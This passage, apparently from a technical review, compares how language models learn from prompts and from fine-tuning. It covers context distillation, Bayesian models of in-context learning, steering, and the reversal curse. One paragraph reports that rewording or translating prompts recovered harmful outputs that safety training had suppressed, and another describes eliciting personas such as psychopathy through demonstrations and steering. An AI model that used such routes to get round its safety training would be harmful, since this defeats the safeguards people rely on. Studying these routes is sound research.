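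| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 / 75.8% | 63.8 / 52.6% | 41.2% | 69.5 / 65.4% | 19.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B with 4B teacher | 0.0 / 10.9% | 73.4 / 86.5% | 5.6% | 74.5 / 70.1% | 13.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.6 / 63.4% | 61.7 / 61.6% | 15.9% | 62.0 / 62.0% | 14.3% |

The clearest case is the first row, where distillation raised the model's score without the prompt from 60.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the original model's score with the prompt. When given the prompt again, the distilled model scored 65.3%, almost eight points below the original model with the prompt.

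The harm figures for games and mathematics are harder to interpret because the models chose their tokens partly at random. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. The 15.9% for mathematics may be mostly due to this randomness, since accuracy hardly changed. On the medical and safety questions, the models always chose the most likely token, so random token choice cannot explain the harm. However, Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

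Other studies have found the opposite. In *Prompt Baking*, returning the demonstrations to the distilled model often raised its accuracy above that of the original prompted model. Charakorn and colleagues found slight improvements on two sets of long documents when the model could reread the document, but not on short passages.

Wang and colleagues trace the harm to the loss, which constrains the student's outputs without the prompt and leaves its outputs with the prompt free to drift. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term:

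L = L_distillation + β · KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | c, x) )

Training treats the first distribution in the new term as fixed, so the term moves the student's prompted outputs towards its unprompted ones and not the reverse. β was 0.5 in most configurations. Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. It usually kept or improved accuracy without the prompt.

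A model could also satisfy the new term by learning to ignore the prompt. The second Frozen Lake row suggests that this can happen. The prompt still raised that student's win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%, and anchoring removed this benefit. A student whose behavior stays stable when the prompt returns may therefore not have absorbed the prompt's contents.

### What could cause the harm

Returning the prompt after distillation lowered accuracy noticeably in some tests. This rules out, as a general explanation, that distillation and the prompt activate the same circuit and that distillation already activates it as much as possible. If that were true, returning the prompt would change nothing. Qwen3-8B's results on safety questions fit this explanation, with an accuracy of 78.5% without the prompt and 78.2% with it, but the prompt had barely affected that model before distillation either.

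If the shared effect does not saturate, the student might apply it twice. In the moderation example, the prompt raised the probability of "harmful" from 10% to 80%, a change of 3.58 in its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "harmless"). The original model might call a harmless comment harmful with a probability of 0.7%. One such change raises this to about 20%, which still leaves the right answer more likely, but a second raises it to about 90% and makes the answer wrong. This would also explain why the prompt sometimes helps, since a student that has absorbed only part of the effect can benefit from more of it.

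Doubling is plausible where a prompt and training add nearly the same vector, as Blank and colleagues found for the cat preference. It also fits the training curves, since the gap between unprompted and prompted accuracy in the harmed configurations usually widened as training continued. But it does not easily explain the smaller model's result on Sokoban. The prompt made no difference to that model's win rate before distillation, so there was no obvious effect to double, yet it lowered the distilled student's win rate by 18 points.

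The student may instead have learned the behaviour through a separate mechanism, leaving the one the prompt uses in place. The two mechanisms would then combine in ways that were not tested in training, with good or bad results. Nearly every row of the table is compatible with this explanation, so the table provides little support for it.

Finally, training may have damaged the mechanisms that the model uses to read the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B also lost accuracy on safety questions while learning the medical prompt, so training affected more than the prompt's subject. In another experiment with this model, Wang and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. The prompted student matched the teacher perfectly at the start, because they were the same model. After ten steps, the student's accuracy with the prompt had fallen from 79% to about 66%, and it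 then gradually recovered. Learning to work without the prompt evidently disrupted the model's ability to use it, though doubling could also cause this early fall.

The available hidden-state measurements do not show whether the student has recreated the prompt's effect, because they compare each model only with itself. On 16 Sokoban positions, Wang and colleagues compared each model's states with and without the prompt while it read the same answer. The original model's states diverged from the middle layers onward, and the distilled student's diverged less. In the anchored student, the similarity stayed above about 0.997 in every layer, as it would if the model ignored the prompt. Answering the question would require comparing the unprompted student with the prompted original model.

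Interventions could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. If training damaged the model's ability to read prompts, an unrelated prompt of the same length should also lower accuracy. If the student applies the prompt's effect twice, once from its training and once from the prompt, subtracting the prompt's average vector while the prompt is present should restore the lost accuracy. If training and the prompt act through separate routes, resetting the attention heads that carry the prompt's effect should restore the lost accuracy and leave the student's unprompted accuracy unchanged.

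## Bayesian accounts of prompts and fine-tuning

Bayesian accounts of in-context learning hold that a language model treats its prompt as evidence about which task, topic or character underlies the text. Some versions add that fine-tuning changes the prior probabilities the model assigns to these possibilities before it reads the prompt. If both claims are right, prompting and fine-tuning both change how probable the model treats each possibility as being, and one could in principle calculate how many demonstrations would have the same effect as a given amount of fine-tuning. These accounts mostly concern behaviour, so they could hold regardless of which attention heads or weight matrices carry out the inference.

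### Inferring a concept from text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace in-context learning to the text that language models train on. A document usually keeps to one latent concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that infers the concept from the first few sentences will predict the rest better, so training rewards this ability. The model can then use the same ability on a prompt. If the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish".

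The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(answer | c, prompt) · P(c | prompt)

In the capitals prompt, Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the three demonstrations do not distinguish the two concepts. Suppose the query is Australia, and the model gives "capitals" a probability of 75% and "largest cities" 25%. The formula then gives Canberra 75% and Sydney 25%. Adding the pair Brazil–Brasília would strongly favour "capitals", because Brazil's largest city is São Paulo.

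Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference finds the right concept under the following conditions:

- Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves.
- The language model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt occurred in the training text, and every concept has a prior probability above zero.
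- A delimiter, such as a new line, separates the demonstrations, and no concept makes it much more likely than another does.
- Demonstrations begin roughly as text after a delimiter began in training, and the prompt's concept does not completely rule out any move between states.

The last two conditions are there because a list of demonstrations is unusual text. In a biography, "German" might come before an occupation, but hardly ever before "Mahatma Gandhi". Each of these jumps gives the model misleading evidence. The theorem therefore requires a demonstration of k tokens to carry more information than the jumps can distort. For every wrong concept c,

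Σⱼ KLⱼ(c*‖c) > ε_start + ε_delimiter

where c* is the right concept and j runs over the k tokens. KLⱼ is the average KL divergence between the two concepts' predictions for token j, and the two ε terms limit the error from the start of a demonstration and from the delimiter. If the condition holds, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows. Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet, because they add terms only on the left.

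Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, an artificial dataset of about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on it became more accurate with more demonstrations and with longer ones. Demonstrations did not help when the training data came from a single concept or had random transitions between tokens, so the mixture of concepts seems to matter. LSTMs, an older recurrent network without attention, learned from demonstrations even better than the transformers did. This result is compatible with the Bayesian account but hard to explain by attention alone.

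### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule is easier to use in the form of odds. Let c be the demonstrated concept, c′ all the alternatives together, and x the demonstrations. Then P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x), and the same holds for c′. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(x):

P(c|x) / P(c′|x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x|c) / P(x|c′)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

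If the demonstrations are independent given the concept, the likelihood ratio is a product of one factor per demonstration, so each demonstration adds its own term to the log-odds.

Suppose a concept has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each demonstration is twice as likely under it as under the alternatives, so each one doubles the odds. The odds are 64 to 99 after six demonstrations and 128 to 99 after seven, so the concept becomes more likely than not at the seventh. If the prior odds are instead 16 to 99, they reach 128 to 99 after three demonstrations. This 16-fold increase in the prior odds has the same effect as four demonstrations, because four doublings multiply the odds by 16.

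Equal steps in log-odds produce an S-shaped curve in probability. In the first example, the concept's probability is 1% without demonstrations, 56% after seven and 99.4% after 14. A model's behaviour can therefore change suddenly partway through a long prompt even if the evidence builds up steadily.

### Adding demonstrations and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used this equation to predict how demonstrations and steering combine. They propose that demonstrations supply the likelihood ratio, while a steering vector changes the prior odds, because it pushes the model towards a concept by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

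They tested this on personas that assistant models normally avoid, such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the answer was yes or no. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all with answers that fitted the persona. Bigelow and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between average hidden states for contrasting answers, and added it at one layer with various positive and negative strengths. For N demonstrations and a steering strength m, they fitted

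log odds of the persona's answer = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how evidence accumulates.

On steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across five personas. The formula also gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

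N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The formula was about as accurate in predicting the probabilities of two other small models and of Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

A formula with four fitted numbers can match many S-shaped curves, so these correlations alone do not establish that the model performs Bayesian inference. The way the effects of steering and demonstrations add up is more informative. If steering made each demonstration more persuasive, γ would have to change with the steering strength, but a single γ was enough to describe the curves at all strengths within a limited range.

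Beyond that range, strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, regardless of how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many random prompts, so it may describe individual prompts less well.

The fact that the effects of demonstrations and steering add up in log-odds also does not imply that they change the hidden states in the same way. When Bigelow and colleagues calculated the steering vector from prompts that already contained a demonstration, its similarity to the original vector dropped sharply. The new vector also had a weaker effect than the original when both were scaled to the same length.

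### Why later demonstrations count for less

For an ideal Bayesian learner with independent and equally informative demonstrations, every demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, and α is zero. Bigelow and colleagues let α be larger because earlier work had found that a model's loss on successive demonstrations falls as a power law. If the nth demonstration adds An^(−α), the total after N demonstrations is approximately

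A(1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α)) ≈ [A/(1−α)] N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

This greatly changes how many demonstrations a change in the prior can replace. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is the logarithm of 2, so that evidence grows with the square root of N. A concept with a prior of 1% then needs 44 demonstrations instead of seven to become more likely than not. Multiplying its prior odds by 16 reduces that number to seven, which saves 37 demonstrations rather than four.

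The exponent was added to fit models' observed behavior and does not follow from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner could also discount later demonstrations if it treated them as partly redundant rather than independent evidence. The fitted curve cannot show whether a language model discounts them for this reason or because it uses long prompts inefficiently.

### Fine-tuning as a change of prior

Fine-tuning resembles steering closely enough to suggest that it also changes the prior. Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA often acts largely as a constant added vector, and adding a constant vector along a concept's direction would shift the log-odds by a constant. But Bigelow and colleagues tested only prompts and steering. Extending their result to fine-tuning assumes that training adds a vector in the concept's direction, and that the vector is small enough for its effect on the log-odds to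 remain linear.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had already argued in 2023, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A model could then seem to have lost an ability when it still had the ability but no longer inferred that the prompt called for it.

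To test this, they rewrote prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability, for example by translating them from English into another language. This partly restored in-context learning that instruction tuning had weakened and reasoning that fine-tuning on code had weakened. It also recovered some harmful outputs that safety training had suppressed.

Under the odds equation, an unusual prompt could offset the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of its own task by 100, and translating the prompt makes it 200 times less likely under that task relative to the alternatives. The odds of the fine-tuned task are then half what they were before fine-tuning, so the model can return to the older task.

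The recoveries are good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased these abilities, and they agree with Jiang and colleagues' later finding that restoring a function vector can reverse forgetting. But they do not show that only the prior had changed. Translation would also help if fine-tuning on mostly English data had changed how the model does a task in English but not in other languages.

### Changing a concept or adding one

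Fine-tuning could also change a concept's content, meaning the answers the model gives once it has inferred the concept, or add a concept that the model did not have. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that can help to distinguish these possibilities from a change of prior. After N demonstrations that all fit the same task, the probability of the right next answer is

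(P₊^(KN+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(KN+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(KN) ρ₊ + P₋^(KN) ρ₋)

P₊ is the probability of a right answer under the demonstrated task, P₋ is the same probability under the alternatives, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the task and the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. With K = 1, P₊ = 0.9 and P₋ = 0.45, each demonstration doubles the odds of the demonstrated task, as in the earlier example. The table gives the probability of the right answer for four hypothetical models.

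| Model | No demonstrations | 7 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a prior of 1% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Prior odds 16 times higher | 51% | 88% | 90% |
| Content weakened, P₊ = 0.6 | 45% | 46% | 56% |
| Concept missing, with a prior of zero | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Changing the prior affects how many demonstrations the model needs to reach the same final accuracy. Changing the content alters the final accuracy itself, which would be 60% in the third row. It can also increase the number of demonstrations needed, because weaker predictions make each one less informative. If a concept's prior is zero, no number of doublings can raise it, so fine-tuning that added the concept would turn a flat curve into a rising one. A very small prior looks much the same in practice, since a concept with a prior of 10⁻³⁰ would need 100 of these demonstrations to reach even odds.

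*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar limit in a linear model, where in-context learning can change the model's estimate only in directions that the learned prior supports. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to fit the new data, with an optional penalty for moving them far from their pretrained values.

Whether fine-tuning changes a concept's prior or its content also depends on how finely one divides concepts. If "helpful assistant" is one concept, fine-tuning that shortens its answers changes its content. But the same training changes only the priors if "brief assistant" and "talkative assistant" are separate concepts. Researchers do not observe a language model's concepts directly, so the claim that fine-tuning changes only the prior is hard to test unless they fix the list of concepts in advance.

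### Fitting the formula before and after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues used artificial data, which let them set that list themselves. They pretrained small GPT-2-style models on five concepts in equal proportions, then fine-tuned them on one of the five. For each amount of fine-tuning, they measured how the models learned from demonstrations and refitted the formula.

Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but not the content. With more data, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured concept, and larger models needed more data for this shift. The models also became worse at predicting text from the other four concepts even after inferring the right one, so heavier fine-tuning had changed the content as well.

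Direct preference optimization, a form of preference fine-tuning, changed the content more. It lowered the fitted probabilities within every concept, including the favoured one.

Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model had lower fitted priors for harmful answers and undesirable personas, but its posterior for such behaviour still rose to a plateau when the prompt contained enough demonstrations of it. They take this as further evidence that real instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

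This is the most direct evidence for the prior account, because it compares models before and after fine-tuning instead of extrapolating from steering. However, the priors are estimated from the shape of a learning curve, and formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fit the curves about as well. On the artificial data, before fine-tuning, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. After supervised fine-tuning, a logistic formula fitted slightly better. Across seven real language models, the four formulas had almost the same average error, 16% to 17% of the average probability. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that Bayesian inference is compatible with how language models behave.

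### Order and invented data

If demonstrations are independent given the concept, their likelihoods multiply, so their order makes no difference. But real models are sensitive to order, as Shen and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B. Xie and colleagues saw the same in their artificial setting, where accuracy varied by 10–40% across the 24 possible orders of four demonstrations.

This counts against ideal inference from independent examples. It is less of a problem for Bayesian inference in general, because order carries much information in ordinary text. If a model has learned this, Bayesian inference could give different predictions when a prompt's sentences are reordered, even if the user meant the order to be arbitrary.

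*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a related requirement on data whose order should not matter. Suppose a model has read several patients' outcomes and gives the next patient a 70% chance of recovery. The model then generates an outcome for that patient, adds it to the prompt and predicts the following patient's chance of recovery. The new prediction might be 72% after a recovery and 65.3% after a failure. The average, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, must still be 70%, because the model cannot learn anything about real patients from an outcome it made up.

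This requirement is called the martingale property. The tested models satisfied it over short runs of generated data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The result is strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference on this kind of data, but the models may still approximate it on shorter sequences.

### Tasks that training did not contain

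Bayesian inference over a fixed set of tasks can only choose or blend tasks from that set. As this predicts, Xie and colleagues' transformers failed on prompts from unseen concepts. But other transformers can learn tasks that were not in their training data, which looks like a serious problem for the Bayesian account.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) compares transformers trained on different numbers of regression tasks. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like an ideal Bayesian learner whose prior included only those tasks, and they could not solve new ones. When trained on many more tasks, the models solved new ones and no longer behaved like a Bayesian learner limited to their training tasks. In one series of small models, this change occurred at roughly 2,900 tasks.

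Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that whether this is Bayesian depends on the assumed prior. They distinguish two strategies that both use Bayes' rule, but with different priors. A memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks, while a generalizing predictor assumes that it comes from the wider distribution that produced the training tasks.

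Suppose a model has trained on two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and now sees three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor gives the first urn a 94% probability and predicts red with 76% probability. If the generalizing predictor assumes that every proportion of red is equally likely, it predicts red with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. Given a long series of draws from a new urn with 50% red balls, the generalizing predictor will settle near 50%. The memorizing predictor will usually be close to 80% or 20%, because it considers only the two urns from training.

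Wurgaft and colleagues then treat pretraining itself as a choice between the two strategies:

log odds of memorizing over generalizing = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

In this equation, N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing strategy's advantage in loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the model generalizes. As training continues, the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the model switches to memorizing and becomes worse at new tasks. More training tasks make memorizing more complex, so the switch happens later, if at all.

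They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The theory used only three fitted numbers in each setting and predicted the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly, including under training conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average.

Almost any consistent way of predicting is ideal under some prior, so the reply would explain nothing if researchers could choose a new prior for every result. The successful predictions answer that worry well. But they do not settle how large language models learn, because Wurgaft and colleagues studied small transformers that mostly used one of two known strategies, and modelled the transformers' predictions only on tasks seen in training.

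The spread of the prior also affects how a model handles unfamiliar tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) shows that training on a distribution with more extreme tasks helps a model identify the right task when test conditions change, but makes it generalize less well when training data are scarce.

### Posterior weights in the hidden states

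A model can behave like a Bayesian predictor without representing probabilities for tasks anywhere inside it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for such probabilities in small transformers. In one experiment, they trained a model on sequences of rolls from a fixed set of biased dice. On sequences from those dice, the hidden state was approximately

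h ≈ mean + Σₖ βₖθₖ + current-token part

where θₖ is the task vector for die k. The weights βₖ summed to one and closely followed the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. With a new die, the information needed for prediction lay in directions nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. These directions appeared only when the model had trained on enough different dice.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an instruction-tuned language model when they revisited the persona questions from Bigelow and colleagues. The weights changed with the number of demonstrations much as a posterior would. But this description failed on artificial sequences with nested brackets hidden among other tokens, where no short summary of the context was enough.

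In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the two strategies also use different circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. To recall a known process, the model combined evidence from the whole sequence into a task vector, which its later layers used to retrieve the stored probabilities. To predict an unfamiliar process, it used an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them.

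In-context learning can therefore involve at least two mechanisms, and changing the prior corresponds to only one of them. When a prompt leads a model to recall a task it already knows, fine-tuning could produce the same result by giving that task more weight in advance. But when the model works out a new task from the demonstrations, it has no stored task for fine-tuning to favour.

The equation for the hidden state also suggests a way to test whether fine-tuning changes only the prior, without fitting learning curves. If so, it should alter the weights βₖ at the start of a prompt but not the task vectors θₖ. If fine-tuning changes a task's content, it should alter that task's vector or how later layers respond to it. If it adds a new task, it should add a vector, possibly in a direction the old ones did not cover.

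## Where learning from context and from training generalize differently

The Bayesian accounts mostly concern tasks a model already knows. New facts provide another test of whether prompting and fine-tuning work alike, because the model has to use information that was not in its original training. If it can draw a conclusion from a fact in its prompt but not after being fine-tuned on the same fact, it is using the fact differently in the two cases. The *IA2* experiments found that prompted and fine-tuned models differ in calibration, but with new facts they can differ in whether they can answer.

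### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 facts, the description always came first for another 30, and 30 more appeared in both orders in separate documents. They worded each fact 30 ways in each order used. They then asked the model about facts from the first two groups, using new wordings.

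| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After training on facts that put a name before its description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. This held for all four sizes of GPT-3, and training the smallest one on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents did not help.

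The models easily reversed the statement when it was in the prompt. After three demonstrations of the task, models of all four sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. This comparison favours prompting, because the prompted model was given the relevant sentence, while the fine-tuned model had to learn 90 facts at once.

Berglund and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to train vectors placed before the input. The trained vectors helped Llama 7B predict a description from a name but not the name from the description. The failure may therefore come from learning by gradient descent, whether it changes the weights or the added vectors. But the experiment used a single fact, so the evidence is weak.

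### The same data in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the same dataset in its prompt, usually in full. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated many facts and the model did worse with very long prompts. They measured how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

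On the celebrity facts from Berglund and colleagues, the prompted model reversed almost every fact and the fine-tuned model almost none. Each test had four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always favoured names it had learned to produce as answers in training, whatever the description. Its near-zero score reflects this bias as well as a lack of reversed knowledge.

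The other datasets replaced key words with nonsense so that the model could not already know the facts. One had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each of which appeared in ten training examples. The model was then tested on whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The prompted model again did better than the fine-tuned one, but by a smaller margin. Nonsense words may make a long prompt harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the prompted model's score considerably.

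Another dataset had 69 syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The prompted model did much better than the fine-tuned model, which still did better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone give the right answer for some kinds of syllogism.

### Where fine-tuning does generalize

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The relations between the categories came from the real world, but their names and properties were nonsense words. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model answered questions about reversed facts correctly more often than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may have inferred the reversals from related facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that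 eagles have wings, which makes it easier to answer that eagles are birds.

The prompted model was still better at reversals and syllogisms. But it had hardly any advantage on categories when the articles said only which larger category they belonged to. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The advantage of context therefore depends on how well a model can use a long prompt.

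Learning procedures gave a different result from learning facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented rules for rewriting mathematical expressions, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep". The prompted model generally did better with few examples, and the fine-tuned model improved with more. Both did about as well on new combinations of rules as on combinations from their examples. On this task, the methods seem to differ more in how many examples they need than in what they can generalize to.

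A fine-tuned model can also combine facts from separate training examples. For example, one model inferred which city a codename stood for. But the codename appeared in both the training examples and the test question, so the model didn't have to reverse a fact.

### Why direction matters in training

Given either the subject or the object of a sentence in the prompt, attention can retrieve the other. Suppose the prompt says that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The film's title comes after her name, so the hidden states at the title can already contain the name. If the question gives the title and asks for the director, a head at the end of the question can match the title to its earlier occurrence and copy the name from there. If the question gives the name instead, a head can find the name in the earlier sentence and copy what followed it.

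Training on the sentence is more one-sided. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), the objective directly reinforces predicting B from a text containing A, whereas the reverse question requires predicting A from a text containing B. A simple model with two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, shows the consequence. The model is a table of scores, with a column for each name in a question and a row for each possible answer. All scores start at zero, so every answer has a probability of 25%.

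One gradient step of size 1 on "Alice's husband is Bob" changes only Alice's column. Bob's score there rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25 each. Bob's column stays at zero because Bob was not in the question, so the model still does no better than chance when asked who Bob's wife is.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. After training in one direction, the model gives the right answer to a reversed question exactly the same score as the other candidates. The proof does not cover large models, which share weights between names, so that a training step on one name could in principle help with another.

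Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation in larger models by hiding words in the training text and training the models to restore them. Sometimes the hidden words include the name that comes first in a sentence, so the model must predict it from the rest. With this method, a model that reads text in both directions scored 86.4% on celebrity reversals, and a left-to-right model scored 45.0%. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the first-occurring name, and the same happened on two other datasets. An older remedy, from Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trains on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which also makes the model predict the first-occurring name from the words that follow it.

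Even the models that learned to reverse facts seem to have stored the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that MLP activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier could not tell the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The two directions could still be connected nonlinearly.

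A model can learn to reverse facts even if it never sees the reversed versions in training. Ma and colleagues added sentences to the training data that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". With 100 invented couples, this raised the reversal accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from about zero to about 50%. Accuracy reached almost 100% when each name was a single token but only 10% with three-token names. This result is compatible with that of Coda-Forno and colleagues, because the added sentences train the model to produce "Alice" as an answer, though never from "Bob".

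### Reversal as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to how transformers represent people and things. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain combines information from different places into a single concept. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers have a similar difficulty. A transformer represents a name in the question in its early layers and a name it is about to produce in its late layers, and it may not link the two representations to the same person.

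They tested this with small transformers and invented facts. The training data contained both directions of each fact for one group of entities and only one direction for another group. When each entity was a single symbol with its own vector, the models learned to reverse the facts in the second group. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When the entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, ordinary transformers scored 0.0%.

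The success with single symbols shows that a gradient step can affect more than the trained direction. If the same vector represents Bob in questions and in answers, training that changes it for one use also changes it for the other.

Names with shared parts cause a further problem during training. Suppose a layer builds the vectors for two people, a and b, from the same units, with activations α for the first person and β for the second. A gradient step of size η changes the first vector by

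Δa = −η(‖α‖² gₐ + (α·β) g_b)

where gₐ and g_b are the loss gradients for the two vectors. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1. The step moves a along the other person's gradient half as strongly as along its own, so learning about one person interferes with learning about the other.

Wang and Sun then trained a model to predict the vector of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. This made reversal possible, though less reliable in deeper models and when more entities shared parts of their names. Adding a memory layer that kept the entities' vectors separate improved reversal further. Both changes require the researchers to know where each entity appears and which name belongs to it, so they are not general solutions.

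On artificial arithmetic puzzles with up to about 6,500 facts, the redesigned model beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. Storing facts in the weights therefore does not by itself prevent a model from using them flexibly.

### Could the training format explain the gap?

A fine-tuned model may also learn a fact but fail to retrieve it because the question looks unfamiliar. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show how large this effect can be. They trained two copies of a small open model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw each fact in five forms, including a question and a dialogue, and the other saw only statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all given as statements.

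When the prompt began "The capital of X is", both copies gave the new capitals more than 99% of the time. When it was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen, the copy with varied earlier training scored 97.7% and the other scored 0.0%. Adding one fixed vector to the hidden state just before the answer raised the second copy's score to 92.1%, which shows that it had learned the facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also reports that varied examples make new facts easier to use.

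A wrong answer after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model has not stored a fact. Some of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning probably comes from the format of the training data. But Jang and colleagues gave the country and asked for the capital in every question, so they did not test reversal.

Unfamiliar wording explains the reversal failure less well. Berglund and colleagues' models could answer new wordings in the trained direction and had seen other facts in both orders. The strongest control comes from Coda-Forno and colleagues, who trained a model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts. The training data gave 99% of them in both directions, but after ordinary training the model still correctly reversed almost none of the other 200. In the capitals experiment, practice with a question form on some facts carried over to others. Practice in reversing facts did not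 carry over in this way.

These results are good evidence that models use new facts differently depending on whether the facts come from the prompt or from fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about tasks that rely on knowledge the model already has, such as naming Egypt's capital.

### Making stored facts available again

Models can improve their own training data by drawing inferences from it in context. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training texts in its prompt and write down what followed from them. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could infer that zax are shorter than trillips. It also combined facts from different documents. Fine-tuning on the original texts plus these inferences did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals, and in many cases better on the invented categories. The model still had to be trained on the reversed statements,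 but it could generate them itself.

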